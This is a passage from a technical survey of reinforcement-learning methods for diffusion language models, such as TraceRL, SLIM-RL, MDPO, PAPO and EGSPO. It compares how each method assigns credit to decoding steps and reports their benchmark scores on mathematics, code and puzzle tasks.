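| 16 | 4 | 4 | 3.55 |

SDAR-4B commits about two tokens per pass at block size 16, so a typical block takes about eight steps. The average is still close to 13 because a single slow block raises the count for the whole answer.

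Wang and colleagues tested the effect of merging by training LLaDA-8B on programming problems for 60 steps. Its accuracy on MBPP started at 33.2%.

| $s$ | MBPP accuracy (%) | A100 GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 36.7 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 35.6 | 2.1 |

The times fit a fixed time of about 1.6 hours plus 2.1 hours divided by $s$. Merging can therefore save at most a little over half of the total time, because the program must still generate and check the rollouts. Accuracy fell as $s$ rose, which fits the idea that closer tracking helps, but differences this small could be noise.

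### The value model

The basic version of TraceRL gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. An optional second network, the value model, predicts the final reward from the partly masked text before each step. Wang and colleagues assign the reward to the last decoding step and zero to all earlier ones. With their default settings, each token's advantage is then the final reward minus the value predicted for that token.

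Suppose the value model predicts 0.3 early in a rollout and 0.9 near the end. If the answer is correct, with a reward of 1, the early tokens get an advantage of 0.7 and the late ones 0.1. If the answer is wrong, with a reward of 0, the advantages are −0.3 and −0.9. The late tokens get the larger penalty because they were added to a text that looked likely to lead to a correct answer.

The value model mainly made training steadier, reducing the variance of the training reward by about 45% on SDAR-4B and 35% on SDAR-1.7B. But it was not essential, since Wang and colleagues trained their 8B model on mathematics without one.

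It can also use rewards for intermediate steps. In one experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B graded each stretch of 200 tokens, and SDAR-1.7B learned faster than with final rewards alone. The comparison run also lacked a value model, so the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the extra rewards.

### Comparisons with random masking

Before using reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues tested whether following the decoding order helps in supervised fine-tuning. They collected 2,000 solutions written by a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. To find the order in which Dream-7B would fill in each solution, they repeatedly revealed the two tokens it was most confident about. They then fine-tuned Dream-7B on the solutions in several ways and tested it on MATH-500 with a prompt that did not ask for reasoning.

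| Masks used in fine-tuning | Tokens processed (millions) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random over the whole answer | 1.1 | 39.6 |
| Random over the whole answer, 35 copies | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| Random within blocks of 16, left to right | 39.2 | 52.6 |
| Random within blocks of 16, two copies | 78.4 | 53.4 |
| The model's preferred order | 39.2 | 54.4 |

With equal computation, completing blocks from left to right scored 7.5 points higher than random masking, and following the model's preferred order added only 1.8 more. On SDAR-4B, which always works block by block, the preferred order scored 71.3% and random masks within blocks of 4 scored 70.4%, also with equal computation. The left-to-right block structure accounts for most of the benefit in this experiment, and a gain of one or two points on 500 problems is weak evidence that the preferred order helps further.

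TraceRL improved SDAR's mathematics, with blocks of 4, more than random masking within each block did. It also beat a coupled variant, which masks each answer twice so that every token is hidden in exactly one copy. TraceRL also did better on programming, with LLaDA-8B and a version of Dream-7B specialized for code. In the Dream experiment, answers averaged 380 tokens and $s$ was 8, so TraceRL needed about 47.5 passes per answer. The coupled comparison is fairer because Wang and colleagues gave that method 50 masked copies per answer, close to TraceRL's number of passes, but gave plain random masking only 25.

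### The TraDo models and larger blocks

Wang and colleagues applied TraceRL to SDAR-4B and SDAR-8B and called the resulting models TraDo. They trained first on mathematics, then on programming, then on mathematics again. Each training step used 128 problems with 32 rollouts each. For mathematics, they kept only problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. The scores below come from decoding a fixed number of tokens per step. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 hard competition problems, and LiveCodeBench-V2 tests programming.

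| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAR-4B | 70.2 | 90.2 | 5.0 | 15.6 |
| TraDo-4B | 75.6 | 91.2 | 8.3 | 18.7 |
| SDAR-8B | 74.3 | 91.1 | 11.8 | 18.5 |
| TraDo-8B | 78.5 | 92.3 | 13.3 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (autoregressive) | 74.0 | 89.9 | 8.2 | 26.9 |

TraDo-4B outscored the larger Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 and GSM8K, although SDAR-4B was already slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. The gain on AIME is one more problem out of 30. TraDo-8B-Thinking reached 87.4% on MATH-500, but it also had supervised training on 75,000 long solutions, so TraceRL alone does not account for that score.

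Training also made the models more confident, which lets a threshold decoder commit more tokens per step. On MATH-500, the 4B model went from 2.28 to 2.63 tokens per step, a 15% speedup. Its answers also grew longer, so the number of steps per answer fell only from 240 to 229. For the 8B model, the number of steps per answer rose from 228 to 240.

Larger blocks allow more parallel decoding, but models trained on small blocks lose accuracy with them. SDAR-4B scored 67.4% on MATH-500 with its usual blocks of 4 and a confidence threshold, but 60.2% with blocks of 8. Wang and colleagues adapted it to blocks of 8 in two phases. For the first 60 steps, they trained with blocks of 8 but generated rollouts with blocks of 4 to keep the rollouts good. For another 40 steps, they used blocks of 8 for both. The adapted model scored 67.7% with blocks of 8. This restored the lost accuracy but was still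 below the 71.8% that TraDo-4B scored with blocks of 4.

*T\** (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a curriculum. It starts from a model with blocks of 4, trains it with TraceRL, doubles the block size and repeats. In each update, half of the rollouts use block boundaries shifted by half a block, so that the model does not come to depend on where blocks begin. Applying TraceRL directly to SDAR-1.7B with blocks of 8 reduced accuracy from about 56% to the low forties, while the gradual version stayed stable. On SDAR-4B with blocks of 16, GSM8K accuracy rose from 78.2% to 79.6% with direct training and to 89.4% with T\*. The MATH-500 results are less reliable because Xia and colleagues used that benchmark to select checkpoints. The comparison also favours T\* because its models had already been trained in earlier stages, whereas the direct runs had only 30 updates. On the 1.7B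 model with blocks of 8, direct TraceRL made decoding more left-to-right, raising the share of tokens committed at the leftmost open position from 91.5% to 98.4%, while T\* made it less so, lowering the share to 85.4%.

### Sampling, merging and storing steps

AGRPO, which Zhan proposed in 2025, reduces computation by estimating the objective from a sample of decoding steps, as Singh and Belilovsky describe it. If a program scores 8 of 128 steps, drawn at random, and multiplies their total by 16, the result equals the full sum on average. Sampling therefore adds noise but avoids the consistent error that merging steps introduces. AGRPO is aligned in the basic sense because every text it scores occurred during decoding. Whether it is also aligned in order depends on how the rollouts choose their positions. Singh and Belilovsky's own method, PACT, later matched AGRPO's best GSM8K accuracy with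 about half the training compute.

*d2* (Wang, Turok and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of the whole trajectory. Its StepMerge method divides the trajectory into $N$ segments and runs one forward pass per segment, on the text at the segment's start. This is close to TraceRL's merging, except that d2 gives equal weight to each token rather than to each step. The paper proves a bound on the error that shrinks as $N$ grows. StepMerge follows the recorded order but trains only on the rollout texts at the start of each segment. On LLaDA-8B, it outperformed d1 and wd1 on GSM8K, MATH-500, Countdown and Sudoku.

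d2 also includes a method that computes the exact probability in a single pass. The program feeds in the finished answer together with a mask for every position. It restricts attention so that each mask sees only the tokens that the decoder had committed before filling that position. This works only if the model decodes under the same restriction. LLaDA does not, and the estimate was far off: the average log-probability per token was −3.05 instead of the true −0.13. In terms of probability, that is about 0.05 instead of 0.88.

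CJ-GRPO takes the most literal approach. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Masked Diffusion Language Models via Consistency Trajectory Reinforcement Learning*, store the partly masked text and the committed positions at every step, then update the model through all the steps. They compared this with two one-pass estimates on LLaDA-8B, using answers of 128 tokens and 32 decoding steps:

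| Texts used in the update | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1's one-pass estimate | 64.6 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 24.4 |
| Fully masked answer, intact question | 68.8 | 25.0 | 45.3 | 25.7 |
| Every recorded step | 77.5 | 28.8 | 58.2 | 27.8 |

Using the trajectory helped greatly on GSM8K and Countdown but hardly at all on MATH-500. It also required 32 passes per answer instead of one, so the comparison does not show which method works better with the same amount of computation.

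CJ-GRPO is aligned in the basic sense and in order. It is nearly aligned in settings, but the rollouts use a temperature of 1.0 and the tests use none. Its memory use grows with the number of steps. To limit this, Yang and colleagues also tried a decoder that commits 1, 2, 4 and then increasingly more tokens per step, finishing 256 tokens in 8 steps. Matching training to this decoder did not make up for committing too many tokens at once. A model trained and tested this way scored 53.2% on GSM8K, compared with 84.3% for CJ-GRPO with 128 steps.

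### SLIM-RL: cautious rollouts and random masks

SLIM-RL, which comes from a different group than d1, trains on random masks and tries to fix two other weaknesses: errors in the rollouts and noise in the update.

The errors come from the usual threshold rule, which considers each position separately. If ten positions each have a confidence of 0.91, a decoder with a threshold of 0.9 commits all ten. Assuming the confidences are accurate, it should expect 0.9 wrong tokens from that one step. SLIM-RL's $\tau$-budget decoder limits the total instead (its $\tau$ is the confidence threshold, not a trajectory):

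1. Find the masked positions whose confidence $p_i$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$.
2. Sort them by uncertainty, $1-p_i$, from lowest to highest.
3. Commit positions in this order as long as their total uncertainty stays within a budget of $1-\tau$.
4. If no position exceeds the threshold, commit the single most confident one.

With $\tau=0.9$, the budget is 0.10. Positions with confidences of 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94 have uncertainties of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. The decoder commits the first two, for a total of 0.09, and leaves the third masked because it would raise the total to 0.15. If ten positions each have a confidence of 0.91, the decoder commits only one, because two would total 0.18.

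In training with blocks of 16, the expected number of wrong tokens per step averaged 0.17 with this decoder and 0.22 with the threshold rule. The average can exceed the budget because rule 4 sometimes forces the decoder to commit an uncertain token.

The update then discards the decoding order. It masks the finished answer at random and computes one ratio for all the masked positions $M$ together:

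$$\rho_i^{(t)}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j\in M}\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{i,j}\mid x_t,q)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_{i,j}\mid x_t,q)}\right)$$

Here $t$ is again a masking ratio and $x_t$ the masked answer. As in ESPO, a shared importance ratio avoids the noise of many separately clipped ones. The advantage, as in d1, is the reward minus the group mean.

Drawing the masking ratio at random also adds noise, since three draws might all fall near 0.9 and leave out lightly masked texts. SLIM-RL instead uses quadrature, which estimates a curve's average from a few well-chosen points. It always masks each answer at ratios of 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887, and combines the three clipped scores with weights of 0.278, 0.444 and 0.278. These points and weights give the exact average of any polynomial up to degree five. Some noise remains because the mask positions are still random.

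The idea comes from GDPO, the method in *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025). In that paper, four models differed only in the likelihood estimate used in training, and those with more accurate estimates improved more. A three-point estimate beat plain random sampling that used more evaluations.

Finally, SLIM-RL masks early blocks more heavily than late ones, because everything after them depends on them. For block $b$ of $n$, the masking probability is

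$$p_b=t+0.1\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{b-1}{n-1}\right)$$

At $t=0.5$, the masking rate falls from 0.6 in the first block to 0.4 in the last. The average over all blocks stays at $t$, so the schedule changes where the masks fall but not their expected number.

### Results against TraceRL

Zhao and colleagues trained SDAR-4B with blocks of 16 on mathematics only, which makes the two programming benchmarks held-out tasks. They merged four steps at a time for TraceRL. The scores below are from threshold decoding:

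| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 43.5 | 38.8 | 54.5 |
| Plain random masking | 12.8 | 47.7 | 38.7 | 55.2 |
| TraceRL | 25.0 | 60.0 | 36.0 | 44.7 |
| SLIM-RL | 31.4 | 71.0 | 38.8 | 53.4 |

SLIM-RL led TraceRL by 6.3 points on MATH-500 and 11.1 on GSM8K. TraceRL's HumanEval score fell by almost 10 points, while SLIM-RL's fell by about one. With blocks of 4, where TraceRL followed every step, the two methods were practically equal on mathematics, scoring 46.8% and 47.1% on MATH-500 and 88.1% and 88.3% on GSM8K. Neither method's HumanEval score fell. When Zhao and colleagues continued training these models on programming, SLIM-RL finished 4.2 points ahead on MBPP and 3.7 ahead on HumanEval.

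With blocks of 16, SLIM-RL reached TraceRL's best MATH-500 score using 0.46 times as many training samples. SLIM-RL needs 3 samples per rollout and TraceRL needs 3.55, which accounts for a factor of about 0.85. The remaining factor of about 0.54 comes from SLIM-RL needing roughly half as many rollouts. With blocks of 4, SLIM-RL needed 0.81 times as many samples as TraceRL on SDAR-4B and 0.76 times as many on SDAR-1.7B.

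One reason may be that SLIM-RL makes more use of each rollout. TraceRL scores every token once. SLIM-RL masks half of the tokens on average in each of its three copies, so it scores each token about 1.5 times, with different tokens visible around it.

The low starting scores limit how far these results generalize. Zhao and colleagues allowed only 256 tokens per answer. In the TraceRL experiments, the limit was 2,000 tokens, and SDAR-4B's answers to MATH-500 problems averaged 548. With blocks of 4 and threshold decoding, the untrained model scored 67.4% on MATH-500 and 88.9% on GSM8K under the longer limit, but 10.7% and 62.6% under the shorter one. After training, both methods scored about 88% on GSM8K, no better than the untrained model under the longer limit. Answers became shorter during training with every method. Much of the measured gain therefore probably comes from learning to finish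 within the token limit, and a method that shortens answers quickly may not be the best at improving mathematical ability.

### Whether alignment moves into the data

SLIM-RL is not inference-aligned in the basic sense, because its update uses masks that the decoder did not produce. It could still be that the alignment has moved from the update into the data, since the rollouts come from the same cautious decoder that the model uses in testing. Zhao and colleagues trained SLIM-RL with each kind of rollout and tested each model with both decoders, which makes it possible to check. These are the MATH-500 scores for blocks of 16:

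| Rollouts in training | Threshold decoding in the test | Budget decoding in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 26.3 | 27.1 |
| Budget | 31.4 | 32.9 |

With threshold decoding at test time, the model trained on threshold rollouts scored 5.1 points lower than the model trained on budget rollouts, so the match between training and testing was not what mattered. The cautious decoder seems to help because it produces cleaner answers to learn from, whichever decoder the model uses later. With blocks of 4, the choice of rollouts made almost no difference.

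The other components matter about as much. With budget decoding, the full method scored 32.9%, and removing any one part cost 5 to 6 points:

| Change to SLIM-RL | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| Separate ratio for each token | 28.1 |
| Threshold rollouts | 27.1 |
| Same masking probability in all blocks | 27.0 |
| Two masking ratios instead of three | 26.6 |

Each reduced version scores about the same as TraceRL, which reached 26.1% with the same decoder, and far above plain random masking at 13.4%. This suggests that much of TraceRL's advantage over plain random masking comes from a less noisy update, which other techniques can also provide. TraceRL's score fell to 22.9% with budget rollouts, so cleaner answers do not help every method.

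SLIM-RL challenges only the value of following the decoding order inside a block. An SDAR model does not condition on later blocks, so even random masks preserve the left-to-right order of blocks, the part of the trajectory that mattered most in the supervised test on Dream-7B. With blocks of 4, the two groups' results are consistent. Following the exact order added about one point in supervised training and made no measurable difference in reinforcement learning. With blocks of 16, TraceRL ran on merged steps, so its weaker result there is little evidence about the exact trajectory.

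LLaDA, the model on which CJ-GRPO made its large gains on GSM8K and Countdown, has no such built-in order. Zhao and colleagues tested their decoder, but not their training method, on LLaDA. They also did not test TraceRL's recorded steps with a shared ratio and an undivided advantage. That test would show whether the trajectory still helps once the update is less noisy.

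## Choosing and rewarding intermediate steps: PAPO, MDPO and entropy-guided selection

TraceRL trains on every recorded step, or on merged groups of steps, although many steps commit tokens that the model already predicted with high confidence. Its basic version also gives every step the same advantage. Later methods train on only a few steps, give each step its own reward, or do both.

### Choosing steps by entropy

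Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, write the gradient of the expected reward $J$ as a sum over decoding steps:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\text{step }t\mid z_t,q)\right],\qquad A_t=r(y)-V(z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the partly masked text before step $t$, $P_\theta$ is the probability of the step, and $r(y)$ is the reward for the finished answer. $V(z_t)$ is the average reward the model would receive if it continued from $z_t$. The formula does not require estimating the sequence likelihood. In practice, Kunde and colleagues treat the decoder's choice of positions as fixed, so the update applies only to the committed tokens, as in TraceRL.

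Each term in the sum needs its own forward and backward pass. The EGSPO method keeps only $K$ terms, usually 8 out of 128. It picks the steps whose committed tokens had the highest average entropy. The rollout has already computed these entropies, so ranking the steps takes no extra passes.

The choice rests on a limit to how much each step can contribute. If a token has probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability has a length of at most $(1-p)B$, where $B$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the network's raw scores. Since $1-p$ is never larger than $-\log p$, and the average of $-\log p$ is the entropy $H_t$, the length of step $t$'s term is at most

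$$B\,H_t\max|A_t|$$

A step that chooses between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.056 nats, and the limit is about 12 times lower.

### Whether the choice biases the gradient

Choosing steps by entropy biases the gradient. Unlike AGRPO, which samples steps at random, EGSPO always leaves out the low-entropy steps without compensating for them, so the error does not cancel over many updates. Kunde and colleagues describe the selection as an approximation and note that their bound may be loose and does not guarantee the best choice of steps. They also note that their argument for unbiasedness does not cover the practical update.

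They also measured the error on an untrained LLaDA-8B-Instruct. For 128 answers per task, they computed the gradients of all 128 steps and compared the full update with one made from 8 steps. They used cosine similarity, where 1 means the two updates point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Choice of 8 steps | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
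| Evenly spaced | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Random | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

If all steps had gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, a random choice of 8 of the 128 steps would score $\sqrt{8/128}=0.25$, which is close to the measured values. If the gradients of the high-entropy steps are also at right angles to the others, those 8 steps (6%) account for a third to a half of the full gradient's squared length. EGSPO therefore introduces some bias, but makes each update much closer to the full one. The test does not show how the bias changes as the model trains.

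With the same $K$, selecting steps by entropy led to faster learning and better final performance than using evenly spaced or random steps. Evenly spaced steps overtook random ones as training went on. The entropy rule selected steps from the whole trajectory, with slightly more from the middle. Confidence-based decoding starts with easy tokens, and little remains to decide by the end.

Kunde and colleagues measure compute in forward passes, counting a forward and backward pass together as three. A rollout takes 128 passes, and an update on 8 steps adds 32, including 8 for the reference model. The total of 160 is slightly below their figure of 166 for d1. By the same count, training on all 128 steps would bring the total to 640.

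### Correct drafts that the model overwrites

At any step, filling every masked position with the model's prediction gives a complete draft answer that a checker can grade. The rollout already produces these drafts, so grading them does not require a separate value model like the one TraceRL trains to judge partial answers.

In *MDPO*, He, Renz and colleagues (2025) graded the drafts and found that LLaDA sometimes reaches a correct answer and then replaces it in later drafts, which they call over-denoising. On MATH-500, 18.2% of final answers were correct, and on another 9.8% of problems the final answer was wrong but at least one of the 256 drafts was right. On Countdown, the figures were 38.7% and 6.2%. In these cases, the correct answer is only a prediction at masked positions, so it can change as the surrounding text fills in without the decoder erasing any committed tokens.

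These figures come from decoding 512 tokens as a single block, which works poorly for LLaDA in mathematics. With blocks of 128, LLaDA scored 39.4% on MATH-500. Correct drafts also tended to appear in short, separate runs, often very early, so some were probably lucky guesses.

### MDPO's score for each step

MDPO, the method He, Renz and colleagues built on this finding, rewards a step for improving the draft and for leading to good drafts later. If $R_t$ is the reward for the draft at step $t$, the step's score is

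$$s_t=R_t-R_{t-1}+\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}R_j$$

with $R_0=0$ and no final term at the last step. The advantage compares this score with the scores at the same step in the other rollouts for the question, using GRPO's mean and standard deviation.

Take a rollout of five steps whose draft is correct at step 3 and wrong at all other steps, including the last. Suppose the group has three more rollouts: one with correct drafts from step 3 to the end, and two that are wrong throughout. With a single final reward, one rollout in four succeeds, so every step of the overwritten rollout gets an advantage of −0.58. MDPO treats the steps differently:

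| Step | Draft | Advantage from final reward | MDPO score | MDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | −0.58 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | −0.58 | 0 + 0.33 = 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | Correct | −0.58 | 1 + 0 = 1 | +0.30 |
| 4 | Wrong | −0.58 | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1.41 |
| 5 | Wrong | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |

The successful rollout scores 0.75, 1, 2, 1 and 0, and the two failures score 0 throughout. At step 3, the overwritten rollout's score of 1 is above the group's average of 0.75. At step 4, where it lost the answer, it has the lowest score in the group. Its first two steps are neutral because their scores happen to equal the group average.

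MDPO then trains on the 8 steps with the largest advantages in absolute value, so in this example step 4 would come first and step 3 second. The bound behind EGSPO contains both the entropy, which EGSPO uses to rank steps, and the advantage, which MDPO uses. The MDPO update covers every draft token at a masked position, including those the decoder did not commit.

He, Renz and colleagues trained LLaDA for 100 updates and tested it with two block sizes and three numbers of steps. These are the averages over the six settings:

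| Training | MATH-500 | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 22.0 |
| diffu-GRPO | 27.7 | 42.9 |
| MDPO | 30.4 | 69.1 |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the step rewards, because it did not include a version of MDPO with only a final reward. MDPO also trained on a filtered set, the roughly 10% of problems on which the initial model overwrote a correct answer, and in most settings this worked better than training on the full data. The filtering may help simply because the model solves these problems on some attempts and fails on others, so their advantages are seldom zero.

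Rewarding early drafts also led the model to stop writing out its reasoning on Countdown and give the answer directly, in fewer than ten steps. This is a reasonable strategy for a short puzzle, but it may not suit problems that need written reasoning.

### PAPO: entropy and draft rewards together

*Back on Track* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a method called PAPO, which stores the partly masked text at each step of a rollout. For each update, PAPO draws one step at random, with probability proportional to its entropy, and reruns the model on the text stored for that step. If four steps have entropies of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, PAPO draws them with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, whereas EGSPO with $K=2$ would always take the two with the highest entropy. PAPO can draw any step, but its objective does not divide by these probabilities, so high-entropy steps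 get more weight than they would in the full gradient.

PAPO also measures entropy differently, averaging it over all masked positions instead of only those the step commits. This average falls as the text fills in, so PAPO favours early steps.

The reward for a step is the final reward plus the reward for that step's draft. PAPO subtracts the group's mean to get the advantage. Shao and colleagues trained versions with and without each component at a length of 256 tokens. The scores below are averages over answers of 128, 256 and 512 tokens:

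| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diffu-GRPO | 78.1 | 36.5 | 33.9 | 14.1 |
| Recorded steps, uniform choice | 78.0 | 35.1 | 54.7 | 22.2 |
| Recorded steps, entropy choice | 78.3 | 35.4 | 55.0 | 22.1 |
| Uniform choice and draft rewards | 78.4 | 35.9 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| Entropy choice and draft rewards (PAPO) | 79.0 | 36.3 | 60.9 | 24.1 |

Most of the improvement on the puzzles came simply from training on recorded texts. Choosing them by entropy made almost no difference by itself, though it added about 4 points on Countdown once the draft rewards were in place. In mathematics, noise could explain any advantage the full method had over diffu-GRPO.

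The weak effect of entropy seems to conflict with EGSPO's results, possibly because of how PAPO measures entropy. Early in decoding, the model's predictions may be very uncertain at distant positions while the tokens it is about to commit are easy to predict, so high average entropy does not identify a difficult decision.

A draft made in one pass can be a poor guide to the model's final answer, so Shao and colleagues also tried decoding for several more steps before grading. On GSM8K with 128-token answers, 16 steps of lookahead raised accuracy from 73.8% to 75.4% but increased training time from 177 to 255 GPU-hours. They kept the single-pass draft, which needs no additional forward passes.

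A further test used full-sized 9×9 Sudoku, which has far too many grids to memorize. LLaDA's average accuracy rose from 0.6% to 7.3% with PAPO and to 3.6% with diffu-GRPO. An SDAR model's accuracy rose from 2.7% to 20.0% with PAPO and to 13.3% with diffu-GRPO. PAPO kept its advantage on the harder puzzle, but most puzzles remained unsolved.

### The same draft as a reward or a baseline

A second version of EGSPO, called EGSPO-SA, also grades drafts but uses them in the opposite way. It takes the draft's reward $R_t$ as its estimate of $V(z_t)$ and gives step $t$ the coefficient

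$$r(y)+\lambda\big(r(y)-R_t\big)$$

before subtracting the group's average. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term, which is positive when further decoding turned a wrong draft into a correct answer. PAPO adds the draft's reward, while EGSPO-SA subtracts it.

In the five-step example, with $\lambda=1$, the overwritten rollout has a coefficient of $0+(0-1)=-1$ at step 3. The successful rollout has a coefficient of 1 and the two failures have 0, so the group's average is 0 and the overwritten rollout's advantage stays at −1. PAPO's advantage for the same step is +0.25, and MDPO's is +0.30.

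The three methods also train different tokens at that step. MDPO makes the tokens of the correct draft more probable. PAPO's objective, as written, trains the masked positions towards the tokens of the finished answer. Here the correct earlier draft gives an advantage of +0.25, so PAPO would make the wrong final answer more probable. EGSPO-SA trains only the tokens that the decoder committed at step 3, and makes them less probable even if they belonged to the correct draft.

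EGSPO-SA's baseline has a theoretical justification even though it comes from a single rollout. A baseline that depends only on the text before a step adds nothing to the gradient on average, because it applies equally to every token the model might choose at that step. A poor draft therefore makes the full gradient noisier but doesn't bias it, although this guarantee doesn't cover step selection or clipping. PAPO's added reward has no such guarantee and can change the objective the model is trained on.

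Comparing EGSPO-SA with EGSPO isolates the effect of the step rewards. At 256 tokens, they raised accuracy by 3.6 points on Countdown, 2.6 on MATH-500 and 0.7 on Sudoku, but lowered it by 1.4 on GSM8K. On Dream-7B, Countdown accuracy at this length rose from 73.4% to 82.4%. Kunde and colleagues expect drafts to be most useful in puzzles, where each committed token fixes part of the solution. In mathematics, a draft's final number may depend on steps that the model has not yet written.

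### Branching from a partial answer

A more direct way to judge a partial answer is to finish it several times. *d-TreeRPO* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2025) generates rollouts as a tree. Starting from the fully masked answer, the model decodes the first group of blocks $B$ times, then continues each result $B$ times, and so on. The checker grades only the finished answers. The value of a partial answer is the average value of its continuations, and the advantage of a branch is its value minus the value of the text it started from.

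Suppose the tree branches four ways at the start and again at the halfway point, which gives 16 answers. The four half-finished texts lead to 3, 1, 0 and 0 correct answers out of 4, so their values are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The value at the start is their average, 0.25. The wrong answer produced from the first text gets +0.5 for its first half and −0.75 for its second. With a single final reward and no division by the standard deviation, both halves would get −0.25.

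This credit comes from checked answers, but it is coarse, since each branch in the example covers 128 tokens. To save computation, Pan and colleagues estimate the probabilities of all these tokens in one pass from the text at the branching point, as d1 does from the fully masked answer. They prove that the error of this estimate shrinks as the model becomes more confident. They therefore add a loss that trains the model towards its best branches and makes it more certain. Because this loss also reduces exploration, they keep it weak at first and strengthen it later.

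### Credit from the record of confidence

Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Read the Trace, Steer the Path*, look for similar information in the decoding record. Their method, CAPR, keeps a running score for each position that is high if the model's top prediction is confident and stays the same across steps, and low if the prediction keeps changing. During training, the scores influence which tokens the decoder chooses and where it commits them.

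Rollouts share the first half of their decoding steps in pairs and then split. CAPR can stop an unpromising branch early by comparing the average scores, without consulting the checker. The forward passes for one question, with 256 decoding steps per answer, are as follows:

| Rollouts | Finished answers | Forward passes | Passes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 | 2,048 | 256 |
| d-TreeRPO, four branches at two levels | 16 | 2,560 | 160 |
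| CAPR, splitting once at the midpoint | 8 | up to 1,536 | 192 |

Khandelwal and Gupta say CAPR uses 0.6 times as much compute as d-TreeRPO, which is correct per question. But d-TreeRPO produces twice as many answers per question, so it uses less compute per answer. On 4×4 Sudoku, a batch of rollouts took 165 seconds with CAPR and 596 with d-TreeRPO, while each parameter update took about 10 seconds with both. Total training time was about 24 hours for CAPR and 48 for d-TreeRPO.

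To assign credit, CAPR trains a small network, the block critic, that takes the scores at the end of each block as input and learns to estimate the value of the partial answer. CAPR trains the critic on the final reward, spreading 20% of it over the blocks according to how many tokens each one added and giving the rest to the last block. It then converts the critic's estimates into positive weights and multiplies the rollout's ordinary advantage by them.

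Positive weights can change the size of an advantage but not its sign, so CAPR, unlike the tree, cannot reward the good half of a failed answer. The formula also gives larger weights to blocks with higher critic scores, so in a failed rollout it penalizes the better blocks more, which is contrary to the purpose of the weighting. For example, if the rollout has an advantage of −0.5 and two blocks have weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the better block gets −0.75 and the worse one −0.25.

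The critic still helped in the Sudoku ablation, which measured the highest reward during training. Branching alone reached 0.27 and the critic alone 0.48. Combining both with early stopping reached 0.85, and imitating solved rollouts raised this to 0.90. These training rewards do not show how much each part contributes to test accuracy. CAPR is also only partly inference-aligned, because its scores steer decoding in training but not in testing.

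*DTCA* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence to assign credit to individual tokens. Before training, it commits tokens one at a time and measures how much each one raises the model's confidence at the remaining masked positions. These measurements need extra forward passes and vary greatly between rollouts, so DTCA averages them by part of speech. Verbs raised confidence the most, followed by nouns and names, while words such as "the" and "of" raised it little. DTCA turns the averages into fixed weights between 0.8 and 1.2.

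DTCA measures a step's importance as the sum of $w(1-p)$ over its committed tokens, where $w$ is the weight and $p$ the confidence. It trains on the highest-ranked steps that together make up 70% of the total importance, and uses the same weights to scale each token's advantage. It also separately balances the updates that raise entropy against those that lower it.

At 256 tokens, DTCA raised LLaDA from 36.4% to 43.2% on MATH-500 and from 83.2% to 85.3% on GSM8K. Without the contribution credit, the scores were 39.4% and 82.9%. The 3.8-point difference on MATH-500 is large for weights that change an advantage by no more than about a fifth, and with 500 problems, part of it could be chance. A confident prediction can be wrong, so greater confidence at later positions does not necessarily mean that a token helped the model reach the right answer.

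### Scores and training settings

The following scores are for LLaDA-8B-Instruct with 256-token answers. All five methods used LoRA.

| Method | Reward for each step | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGSPO | Final reward only | 86.0 | 37.8 | 81.6 | 93.6 |
| EGSPO-SA | Draft as baseline | 84.6 | 40.4 | 85.2 | 94.3 |
| PAPO | Draft added | 82.4 | 35.6 | 65.6 | 25.0 |
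| d-TreeRPO | Branches | 81.2 | 37.7 | 71.1 | 92.9 |
| CAPR | Block critic | 82.4 | 37.9 | 72.7 | 93.0 |

PAPO's low Sudoku score probably has more to do with its lower learning rate and shorter training than with its rewards. Shao and colleagues trained for 6,000 updates at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, while Kunde and colleagues trained for 10,000 updates at ten times that rate. wd1's Sudoku score also tripled with longer training. Both groups chose their checkpoints by benchmark scores, which inflates the results somewhat.

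EGSPO gives every selected step the same final reward, yet it beat d-TreeRPO and CAPR or came within 0.1 points of them on all four benchmarks. This suggests that finer credit is not necessary for high scores on these tasks, and that the choice of training texts and the amount of training may matter more. However, the three methods come from different groups with different settings, so the comparison does not show that finer credit is useless.

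## Learning what each decoding step is worth: PACT

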